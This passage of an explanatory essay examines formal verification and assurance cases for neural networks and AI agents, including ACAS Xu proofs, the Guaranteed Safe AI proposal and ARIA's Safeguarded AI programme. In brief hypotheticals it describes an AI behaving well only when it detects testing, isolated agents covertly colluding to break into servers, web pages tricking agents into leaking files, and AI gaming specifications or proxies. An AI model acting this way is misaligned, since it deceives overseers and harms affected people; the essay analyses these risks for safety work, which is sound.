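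Khlaaf and Ryan consider verification more promising for systems with a precise specification. Their example is ACAS Xu, where the original table already defines what the networks should do. They expect that some of a vehicle's planning software could qualify too, but not its cameras and other perception systems. The collisions that Bak and Tran found show that even a precise specification is not enough if all its properties are open-loop.

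Pointwise robustness is useful for systems with a known limit on sensor noise, so the verdict against it goes too far. Suppose an aircraft's sensors measure distance, direction and speed to within a known error, and the network is robust at the true values with a radius at least that large. Noise then can't change the network's advice. If this is true at every step of a flight, the aircraft follows the same path as it would without noise, so a closed-loop proof that assumes perfect sensors also covers the noisy flight.

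But this can't be true of every flight, because some will pass close to a decision boundary. For those flights, the closed-loop analysis has to allow for the advice on both sides of the boundary. The argument also requires a known limit on the sensor's error, which is realistic for a distance sensor but not for a camera in the rain.

A defender of certificates could also answer that nobody expects evidence about one component to prove a whole system safe. *When to Trust AI* takes this view and presents certificates for single decisions as tools within a wider safety process. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), which predates TIGARS, offers one way to do this by turning a certified region into a contract. For one ACAS Xu input, the contract guarantees that the network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever its rescaled inputs lie within 0.28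 of that point. A model checker, a program that verifies systems by exploring their possible states, can then use the contract in place of the network.

The contract is more useful than plain robustness because it specifies the correct advice, but it covers only one region. The model checker has to prove that the inputs stay in that region or in others with contracts, and elsewhere it has to allow for any advice. For a vehicle's camera, engineers could write a contract about pixel values, but they couldn't prove that every picture of a pedestrian satisfies it. Khlaaf and Ryan's objection is therefore much stronger for perception than for control. In 2023, *When to Trust AI* still listed methods that combine guarantees about components as a direction for future research.

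### Proofs about the whole loop

Closed-loop proofs are a better answer to Khlaaf and Ryan because they establish claims about what the system does. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One of them, HorizontalCAS, has smaller networks than ACAS Xu, and its proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Bak and Tran report that this proof took 227 hours of processor time, but that the method can allow for sensor noise, inexact turns and slow pilots. Their own method can't allow for these, but it proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same two speeds in 61 seconds. Neither proof covers the fast intruders that caused most of the collisions in simulation.

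Another approach builds the environment model into the network, so that an ordinary verifier can check a closed-loop property. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks of this kind in the 2026 competition, and a third that checks a single run for use in a closed-loop analysis:

| Problem | Size | Environment model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 2 to 6 state variables, about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | The equations of motion, assumed to be correct |
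| Stability of a drone | 6 state variables, 275 parameters | A small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's motion |
| Taxiing an aircraft by camera | 4 inputs, 203,000 parameters | A generative model that produces the camera images |

A neural safety certificate is a trained network that marks some states as safe. The network isn't itself a proof, so a verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety requirement and that the controller's next action from any marked state leads to another marked state. A system that starts in a marked state can then never leave the marked states, just as the car with a = 0.9 can never leave its 10-centimetre strip. The proof has to cover every state within fixed limits, not just a sample of test inputs.

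The drone benchmark uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target and must decrease at every step. In the lane example with a = 0.9, the distance d can serve as the Lyapunov function, because 0.9d + 0.01 is smaller than d whenever d is above 0.1. A car that starts outside the strip therefore keeps moving towards it. With a = 1.1, d can't be used because it grows at every step. For the drone, each query covers a ring of states in which the function lies between two values, and the verifier has to prove stability for the whole ring.

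Such a proof is about the network that imitates the drone. To apply it to a real drone, engineers would have to bound the difference between the two and include that difference in the loop as a disturbance, like the 0.01 in the lane example. Even a small difference can be disastrous if the loop amplifies errors, though it is harmless if the loop shrinks them.

In the taxiing benchmark, the controller steers using camera images, which can't be specified directly to a verifier. A generative model therefore produces an image from the aircraft's distance to the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent all other variation in the image. The verifier must prove that the controller's output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. If it succeeds, a closed-loop analysis can use the formula and the margin in place of the 203,000 parameters.

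This open-loop proof does contribute to a system-level claim, because the researchers chose the property for that purpose. But two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 must represent all the weather, light and markings on the taxiway. As with the slanted digits, the proof covers only what the generative model can produce.

A closed-loop proof has to make assumptions about the environment, however good the verifier is. Bak and Tran note that no collision avoidance system can protect an aircraft from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it, so every proof of such a system has to limit what the intruder may do. This is practical for two aircraft in open sky because a few speeds and angles describe the situation well enough. A proof for a city street would also need a model of pedestrians and other drivers, and nobody has one that is reliable enough.

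## Why general-purpose AI systems cannot yet be audited by proof

ACAS Xu performs one task, with five inputs and five possible outputs. A language-model agent might both answer a company's email and rewrite its billing software. The agent is a language model plus a program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input.

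To audit an agent by proof, an auditor would need five things:

1. a fixed boundary that settles what belongs to the system
2. an environment model that describes everything outside the boundary
3. a specification of acceptable behaviour
4. a proof that someone can find and check with the computing power available
5. a way to confirm that the running system is the one in the proof

Dreossi and colleagues say that one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI is finding suitable ways to formalise the system, the environment and the specification. They were writing about neural networks in general, and all three are harder to formalise for an agent with tools.

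### The boundary of an agent

Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its email, a web browser and a folder of customer files. The model's weights are the easiest part of the system to specify, because they sit in a file that can stay unchanged. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the standing instructions the firm puts before every request, notes the agent has saved from earlier sessions, and every web page it opens. The model receives all of this as text, just like the user's request.

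An auditor can treat this text as part of the system or as input, and neither works well. If the standing instructions are part of the system, the proof no longer applies once someone at the firm edits a sentence. If they are input, along with the web pages, the proof has to hold for any text someone might write, including pages designed to mislead the agent.

Tools also limit what a proof can cover, because they can change the effects of a model's output without changing its weights. If an agent can only draft replies, the output "Pay the attached invoice" is harmless. Once a firm connects the agent to its bank account, the same output moves money. Any theorem about the model's text is still true, but it doesn't cover the payment.

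For autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend starting from the whole service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, and then assigning requirements to components. For an AI agent, that service would include the model provider's servers, the deploying firm's software and every website the agent uses. Most of these belong to parties who have no obligation to the auditor and can change them without notice.

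It is also hard to confirm which system is running, because a customer who reaches an agent over the internet can't see its weights or instructions. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, lists this as an open challenge. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Ammann suggests building on existing techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, but expects adapting them to take further research.

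### From a lookup table to "does no harm"

ACAS Xu had a specification before it had any neural networks, because its original table gave the advice for each situation. Engineers could also state the whole system's purpose in one line, as a minimum distance between two aircraft.

A camera system has no such table. *When to Trust AI* describes traffic-sign recognition as complex to specify as well as to solve. The right answer for a stop sign is obvious, but nobody can define which arrays of pixels show one, and the same is true of pedestrians.

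Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the requirement for the whole vehicle instead of for its camera. Dreossi and colleagues describe searches in which a program turns a scene description, such as the positions of objects, into a picture for the network. The picture counts as a failure only if it causes the whole system to break its requirement. If the vehicle must stay two metres away from pedestrians, the specification needs their positions, which the scene description supplies, but not a definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

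A proof needs a requirement that can be stated mathematically, such as a limit on a measurable distance. For a general-purpose agent, the natural system-level requirement is that it does no harm, and there is no accepted way to write that in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation. Suggesting aspirin is fine for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone with a bleeding disorder. A specification would therefore need a very detailed model of the world, including the person asking.

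One could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. The specification would then not have to describe the outside world, but verifying it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which is difficult for a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, so even people who know all the facts disagree about borderline cases, such as an honest reference that loses someone a job.

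Harm also involves causation, and definitions of causing harm usually compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues cite several theoretical proposals for this. Ammann's example specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. That is precise enough to reason about, but by this measure an agent that ignores an urgent message about a gas leak has harmed nobody. Comparing the agent with a careful human assistant would fix this example but would require a definition of "careful".

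Developers often use something they can count, such as complaints, as a substitute for harm. An agent can reduce complaints by serving customers better or by making the complaint form hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute. A more capable agent is better at finding ways to lower the count without reducing harm, so it needs a more accurate specification than a weaker agent does.

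Learning the specification from people's choices isn't reliable, because most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences, even when the data is unlimited. If someone always orders soup, and soup is the cheapest dish, they may want to save money or they may like soup. An agent that guesses wrong will order the wrong dish once soup is no longer the cheapest.

Narrow requirements are much easier to prove. For example, the firm could require that its agent never delete a file outside one folder. An engineer can enforce this rule in the ordinary program that carries out the model's commands, then prove that the program follows it whatever the model writes. But that proof would not establish whether the letters in the folder are honest.

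### Users and the internet as an environment

Bak and Tran could assume that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, but an agent's environment includes people who misunderstand it, lie to it, forward its messages and act on its advice. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that an accurate one would amount to a general AI.

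They propose to model people by nondeterminism instead. The environment model then includes everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of it. This works well for the user of a door lock, who may press any keys in any order. The engineer proves that the door opens only after the right code.

Auditing by proof works less well for an agent that gives advice. If the auditor's model allows readers to react in any way at all, harm can follow any message, and only an agent that never writes to anyone passes the audit. To get a useful result, the auditor has to assume that readers won't react in certain ways. That assumption requires evidence from observing people, and the model is only as reliable as that evidence.

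The environment can also include other copies of the system. Suppose a company runs hundreds of agents that are meant to be isolated from each other, and they find a way to exchange messages and break into another company's servers together. A bound on how much one model's answer can change when its input changes slightly doesn't rule this out, because every agent could satisfy the bound and still take part. A closed-loop proof could in principle rule out such an attack, but not if its environment model assumed that the agents were isolated.

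### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the main argument for proof at the level of whole systems. The group of 17 knows the difficulties well, since it includes Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped prove that exact verification is NP-complete. They argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear power plants should have to meet standards at least as strict as theirs, and that testing can't supply the evidence that they do.

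Testers can miss serious failures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Testers also assume that the inputs a system receives in use will resemble the test inputs. This assumption fails if an AI system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well only then.

The situation has been compared with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models of safety, but it supports proof less strongly, because bridge engineers reduced failures with approximate models and generous safety margins.

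The proposal has three parts. A world model describes the possible results of each output of the AI system. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a limit on the probability of failure. In the version that gives the most protection, the AI system proposes each action, and the action goes ahead only if the verifier approves it.

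This has a large advantage over the certificates in earlier sections, because the verifier can check the proposed action instead of the network that proposed it. If an AI system draws up a schedule for a power grid, the verifier can check that the schedule never overloads a line, however large the network is and whether or not anybody understands it. For tasks of this kind, checking the action avoids much of the computation needed to verify a neural network.

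Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their proposal by how much safety it would provide. For verifiers, the scale runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Standardised tests are at level 2 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as giving a strong guarantee. For specifications, the top level would encode everything humans might want in every context, though the proposal doesn't require reaching it.

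Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the co-authors, had proposed a more ambitious version in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, every part of a system would carry a proof that it meets its specification, starting with sensors, memory and processors. The proposal starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. Early products could include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time.

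Seshia and colleagues raised the specification problem in 2016 and set out 15 principles for verified AI in a 2022 version of their work. One principle addresses components without a specification, such as cameras. Engineers specify the whole system, and a program then works out which contract each component would have to satisfy for the system to be safe. This contract serves as the camera's specification, but someone still has to show that the camera meets it.

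This research has some official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, including building systems from smaller verified components, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is one of the most detailed critiques of the proposal. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. For example, the engineers of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars used formal methods to show that its onboard software would run correctly. They had no proof that the lander would reach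 the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

Ammann accepts that every model is imperfect but answers that a model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that whatever really happens is among the possibilities it allows. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is vague, but every proof based on that limit is safe to use if the temperature does stay below 50. This also partly answers Dickson's second objection, that a prediction requires complete data about the starting conditions, because an engineer who only needs an upper limit can often work with incomplete data.

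Her example of a good model is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This worked well enough for the robot to beat some human players, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, which Dickson doesn't deny, but not that anyone can make such a model formally sound.

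Dickson also claims that advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Ammann's argument is stronger on this point, because the 2024 proposal explicitly allows weaker guarantees, such as a proof that the chance of exceeding a temperature limit is at most 1%.

Such a limit still depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. The proof can't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from past observations, which makes the guarantee vulnerable to distribution shift again.

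This may be why Dickson expects guarantees for short periods at best. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough. The operator could let a system run for a limited time and shut it down unless there is a new proof by then. Another design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, trusted one. The verifier then only has to look a step or two ahead and show that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. A monitor compares the world model with the sensor readings and switches to the simple controller if they don't match.

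Switching to a backup controller is a strong safeguard for a drone, which can usually hover or land. It is weaker for an agent on the internet, because the controller cannot take back an email that someone has read or a file that a stranger has copied.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But proving safety is harder, because the proof has to cover every way things might go wrong, whereas an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one plan that works. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. This is true, and a good reason to build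 such models, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

Ammann had written that Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A critic in the same discussion called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build sound models that also prove something useful, and added that runtime monitors are an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The point about monitors is unfair, since a monitor checks the assumptions that the proof has to take for granted. The question about psychology is the hardest, and it concerns the least supported part of the proposal.

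Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said one group of proposals would need advances comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentioned that scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. The objection doesn't apply to every proposal about biology. For example, a DNA synthesiser can refuse a fixed list of sequences just by comparing sequences, but to refuse everything harmful it would need to predict what a new sequence does inside a body.

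Ammann concludes only that the approach deserves serious investment. She doesn't claim that it will succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI.

### ARIA's change of plan

The most direct test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 proposal, started it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only if a verified "gatekeeper" checks its outputs.

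The programme has since changed direction several times. Dalrymple cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems for the purpose. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that strand went towards tools for writing and checking proofs.

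ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. By May 2026, Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. Existing physical-systems projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could run to completion. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

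ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to build world models, so they don't refute the original idea. But they leave its most contested part largely untested. Formal methods were already strongest in software, because a program has a clear boundary and its environment is mostly other software. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labour of writing proofs, which AI might reduce.

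### AI systems that write proofs

An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a small proof checker, or kernel, can verify it, so nobody has to trust the AI system. Murray took this approach with his AI-assisted proofs in Rocq. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

The need for proofs that take less work to produce is growing. Ammann mentions a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't review code as fast as AI systems now produce it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, treats it as an open question whether AI-written proofs can secure critical industrial software at a useful speed and scale.

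Dalrymple also expects proof checking to be good training for AI systems. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case, so cheating is much harder.

An AI system can still cheat if the specification is wrong. Suppose you ask for a program that sorts a list, and specify that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could supply a valid proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission, but few would notice a similar one in a 50-page specification for a hospital's scheduling system.

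Ammann acknowledges this problem. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of her programme therefore develops tools that help people write specifications and search them for hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates disagree. If one version of the sorting specification accepts the empty list and the other rejects it, a person can see at once which one they meant. But the person still has to choose, and people may disagree about which specification of harm to use.

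AI systems can also help build environment models by fitting them to data and looking for situations in which the models fail. A kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows from such a model, but not that customers, hackers or power lines behave as the model assumes. If one AI system wrote the specification, the environment model and the proof, the kernel would check only the proof. Ammann lists as an open question how much of this work people can hand over to AI systems, because the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned those systems are.

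### What a perfect prover would leave unsolved

Some of the obstacles would disappear if a prover could instantly settle any precisely stated question about a fixed system. The growth in computing time that limits neural network verifiers would no longer matter, nor would the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a language model. These obstacles are practical, and matching the proof to the running system is mostly a practical obstacle too. A firm could freeze its agent's weights, instructions and tools for a year and use hardware to confirm that nothing has changed. This would be possible, though the firm would have to forgo a year of improvements and security fixes, which is a major sacrifice.

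The prover would often show that the property is false. If some web page can trick an agent into sending out a confidential file, no one can prove that the agent never does this, and the agent needs a better design.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An agent that writes and runs its own code can produce any program, so no prover can settle some questions about its behaviour in every case. Designers can avoid this problem by giving every program a time limit, or by running only programs that come with a proof.

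Two obstacles would remain however fast the prover became. Mathematics alone can't establish that an environment model matches the world. This is also true of ACAS Xu, but an aircraft's flight follows well-tested physics, unlike the reactions of a million users. A proof also can't establish what harm is acceptable, which the people affected must decide. Ammann's programme includes research on how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks, but an agreement reached for one use of an agent may not suit the next.

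Both obstacles are smaller when the task is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security bugs. The C program serves the same purpose as the ACAS Xu table, because the Rust program must do whatever the C program did. The environment model consists of the inputs the program accepts and the capabilities an attacker may have. A verifier can check each translation without analysing the language model. The method already works for some simple kinds of program, though a general solution is a long way off. When the same model gives a customer medical advice, there is no existing program to compare the advice with.

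## How partial assurance is built

Engineers put aircraft, trains and medical devices into service without a proof of the whole system. They combine proofs about some parts with tests, backup equipment and limits on use, and explain in an assurance case why the combination is enough. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and environment. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

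### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a framework for autonomous vehicles that divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. An argument explains why evidence or narrower claims are enough to support a claim. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the exact step they reject.

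A pointwise certificate belongs near the bottom of this structure. For a car with a camera, the claims might be:

1. The car is acceptably safe at pedestrian crossings, on the roads and in the weather for which its maker approves it.
2. The camera network finds pedestrians near a crossing reliably enough for claim 1.
3. In at least 97% of images, electronic noise in the camera can't change the network's answer.

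The evidence for claim 3 could be a verifier's proof that 9,900 of 10,000 test images keep their label under every change of up to two brightness steps per value. (These figures are invented, and much better than the certified accuracy of current photograph classifiers.) The argument also assumes that the noise never exceeds two steps, that the test images are a random sample of what the car will see, and that the car's software gives the same answers as the network in the proof. If the case records these assumptions, an engineer who later fits a cheaper, noisier camera can see that the evidence no longer supports claim 3.

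Claim 2 needs much more evidence, because the certificates don't cover rain, glare, or pedestrians the network misses even in a clean image. Khlaaf and Ryan saw no safety claim that pointwise robustness could support. Claim 3 is a counterexample to their view, though a modest one, since sensor noise is a small part of what can go wrong at a crossing.

Bloomfield and colleagues also expect an assurance case to show that the system will stay trustworthy as its surroundings and the threats to it change. Certificates for one set of weights can't show this, so the case needs a plan for monitoring and updates.

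### From pixel changes to steering angles

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, starts from the hazards of the whole system and works down to requirements for the network. One of its examples concerns a pedestrian crossing:

- **The detection component** must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away.
- **The network** may draw a box around a pedestrian that is at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box containing the whole person.
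- **Its performance and robustness** must meet stated targets, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and finding them whatever their pose.

Someone then has to check that a network meeting these requirements would make the car safe. AMLAS suggests expert review, or a simulation of a system that meets the requirements. If the simulated car still hits pedestrians, the requirements are wrong, however well the real network satisfies them.

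Developers can support each requirement with tests, a formal proof or both. If they use a proof, AMLAS requires them to justify how they translated the requirement into mathematics. They must also show that the network in the proof behaves like the trained one, and that the proof's assumptions about the system and its environment are valid. This last argument is much of the difficulty in using a certificate, but AMLAS doesn't develop it, so developers have to work it out themselves.

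Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical of certificates stated in pixels, because a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 is of little use in predicting how the network will perform in rain. They consider such a bound meaningful only after someone translates it into a quantity that matters in use, such as a steering angle.

For example, suppose a verifier proves that noise in one image can change a car's steering by at most half a degree. If the car has 2.7 metres between its axles and travels at 72 kilometres an hour, a half-degree error held for one second moves it about 65 centimetres sideways. An engineer can compare this distance with the 85 centimetres of free space on each side of the car in its lane, but can't make that comparison with a limit of 0.06 on pixel values.

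Input perturbations also need to be expressed as real-world conditions. AMLAS gives the example of dirt on a lens, which blurs part of the image. Testers can add increasing amounts of blur and report how much the network tolerates. This result is more useful to a safety engineer than a pixel radius, although it isn't a proof.

Errors also differ in their consequences. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70. A verifier can therefore prove targeted robustness, which Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe as a guarantee that one particular wrong label never appears in the neighbourhood. A proof that no slightly altered 40 sign is read as 70 supports a safety claim more directly than a proof that the label never changes, and it can hold even if the network makes less dangerous errors.

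### Proofs for restricted conditions

A developer can make a proof easier by narrowing the conditions under which the system may run, as with the proof for ACAS Xu aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The guarantee then covers every state inside those limits, assuming the environment model holds. But the assurance case must also show that the system detects when it is about to leave the limits and can leave them safely. If an aircraft slows to 950 feet per second during an encounter, for example, the proof does not cover the rest of the manoeuvre.

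Some limits are much easier to check than others. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, describes possible operating conditions for a face recognition system. Faces might have to be at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible. A program can easily measure the size of a detected face, but it may need another neural network to estimate how much of the face is hidden, and that network can also make mistakes.

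Restrictions work best when designers plan for them from the start. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification of life-critical computers is tractable only if the design lends itself to formal methods, and that any one reliability model should have few interacting components. A neural network added to a finished product rarely meets either condition.

### Simple controllers that take over

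A simple backup controller, like the one Ammann describes, lets engineers prove a safety property without analysing the network. The monitor only has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety.

The car in its lane shows how engineers can choose the moment to switch. Suppose they have proved that the simple controller keeps the car in its lane whenever it takes over within 50 centimetres of the centre. A mechanical limit on the steering ensures that the network can't move the car more than 10 centimetres between two checks, and the position sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres. The monitor should then switch when the measured distance exceeds 35 centimetres:

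1. If the sensor reads 35 centimetres or less, the true distance is at most 40.
2. Before the next check, the network can add at most 10, which makes 50.
3. If the next reading is above 35, the simple controller takes over at a distance of at most 50, where its proof applies.

This argument holds for any network, including one that an attacker has swapped in. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such monitor architectures because they let a vehicle benefit from a complex network while relying on it less.

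The argument still holds only if steering and sensor error stay within their limits. If the car finds its position with the same camera that the network uses, fog could push sensor error past its limit just when the network fails. The simple controller also has to protect against the right hazard, since keeping the car in its lane doesn't prevent a collision with a lorry stopped there.

Sensor error also reduces performance. If the sensor were accurate only to 30 centimetres, the monitor would have to switch at a reading of 10 centimetres, and the simple controller would drive much of the time.

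### Monitors that miss the same cases

Some monitors check the network's inputs or answers instead of the state of the system. Grese and Pasareanu describe one that uses verified regions. A clustering program groups nearby training examples that have the same label. For each group, a verifier then proves that the network gives one label everywhere within some distance of the group's centre. While the system runs, the monitor can check whether each new input falls in one of these regions and warn a safety controller if it doesn't.

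Regions built from clusters of examples are usually larger than neighbourhoods around single examples. The proof guarantees that the network gives every input in a region the same label, though that label could be wrong for some of them. Almost every new photograph would fall outside the verified regions, as with pointwise certificates, so the monitor would warn almost every time. The method suits networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

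A second detector is a more common monitor for cameras. Suppose the main detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss 1 in 100,000, the product of the two rates. But if the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the main detector misses, both miss 1 in 2,000, which is 500 pedestrians in a million encounters instead of 10.

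The monitor's own test results wouldn't reveal the problem, because it misses 10,000 of the million pedestrians, or 1 in 100, in both scenarios, which differ only in which pedestrians it misses.

A shared difficulty such as fog is enough to produce the worse result:

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Detector misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
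| Clear | 99% | 0% | about 0.5% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |

In this example, the two programs fail independently within each kind of weather, but their failures are correlated overall because fog makes the task harder for both. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in conventional software. Even if separate teams write two versions of a program without any contact, a failure of one version suggests that the input is difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

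Diversity can still help. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, though experts disagree about how much. A radar monitor would probably share fewer failures with a camera than a second camera would. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation between failures where possible and warn that extra components add complexity and give attackers more targets.

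Measuring the correlation takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails to catch less than 1% of the detector's misses, testers need about 300 detector misses, all caught by the monitor. Collecting them takes about 300,000 encounters. Testing the pair as a single unit would take about as many, since by the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 encounters without a failure. The monitor makes the system safer, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that the system meets that rate. Testers could find detector misses faster with attacks or simulations, but those misses wouldn't be a random sample of the ones on the road.

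### Small filters around large models

A filter can be small enough to verify even when the model behind it is too large, as with the safeNLP networks that could screen questions for a language model. How the filter handles unfamiliar inputs matters at least as much as the proof. If it blocks only the requests it classifies as harmful, it lets new phrasings of harmful requests through. Accepting only inputs in verified regions blocks those phrasings, but also blocks many honest users.

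Ordinary code is often better than a network for filtering outputs. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest drug doses. A short program could reject any dose above the maximum in an approved table, and an engineer could prove that no larger dose gets past it. The guarantee would hold for every prompt and every version of the model. It would not cover whether the patient needs the drug, whether the table is right, or whether a doctor might read the unfiltered suggestion on another screen.

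### Errors in the supporting code

A neural network runs inside conventional software that loads its weights, prepares its inputs and passes on its results. Static analysis tools look for errors in such software by examining its code without running it. Khlaaf and Ryan used a commercial tool, Polyspace Bug Finder, on YOLO, an open-source object detector that their project partners had used in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control. They analysed the detector's core C and C++ code and some third-party code for graphics processors and webcams.

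The tool reported several kinds of potential error:

- Many parts of the code release memory without checking that this is valid. As a result, the program could load incorrect but plausible weights.
- The program sometimes fails to close files or free temporary memory, which could cause crashes and corrupted data.
- Some calculations in the training code could divide by zero.
- Two parts of a webcam demonstration could access the same stored image at once. The network might then classify a corrupted image and miss an object.

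The first of these could invalidate every certificate for the network without any visible sign, because the network would no longer be running the verified weights.

The study was preliminary. A warning from such a tool isn't a confirmed failure, and Khlaaf and Ryan hadn't yet worked out which errors would affect detection. They suggest that a system using YOLO should check that the detector is still running and switch to a safe state if it isn't. Static analysis can rule out some kinds of programming error or at least find many of them, but it can't show that the trained weights recognise pedestrians.

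It also works poorly on Python, the language of most machine learning libraries. A Python variable can hold a number and later a piece of text, which makes the program hard to analyse without running it. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues found almost no suitable tools and advised organisations to consider rewriting safety-critical Python software in a language they can verify.

### The limits of testing

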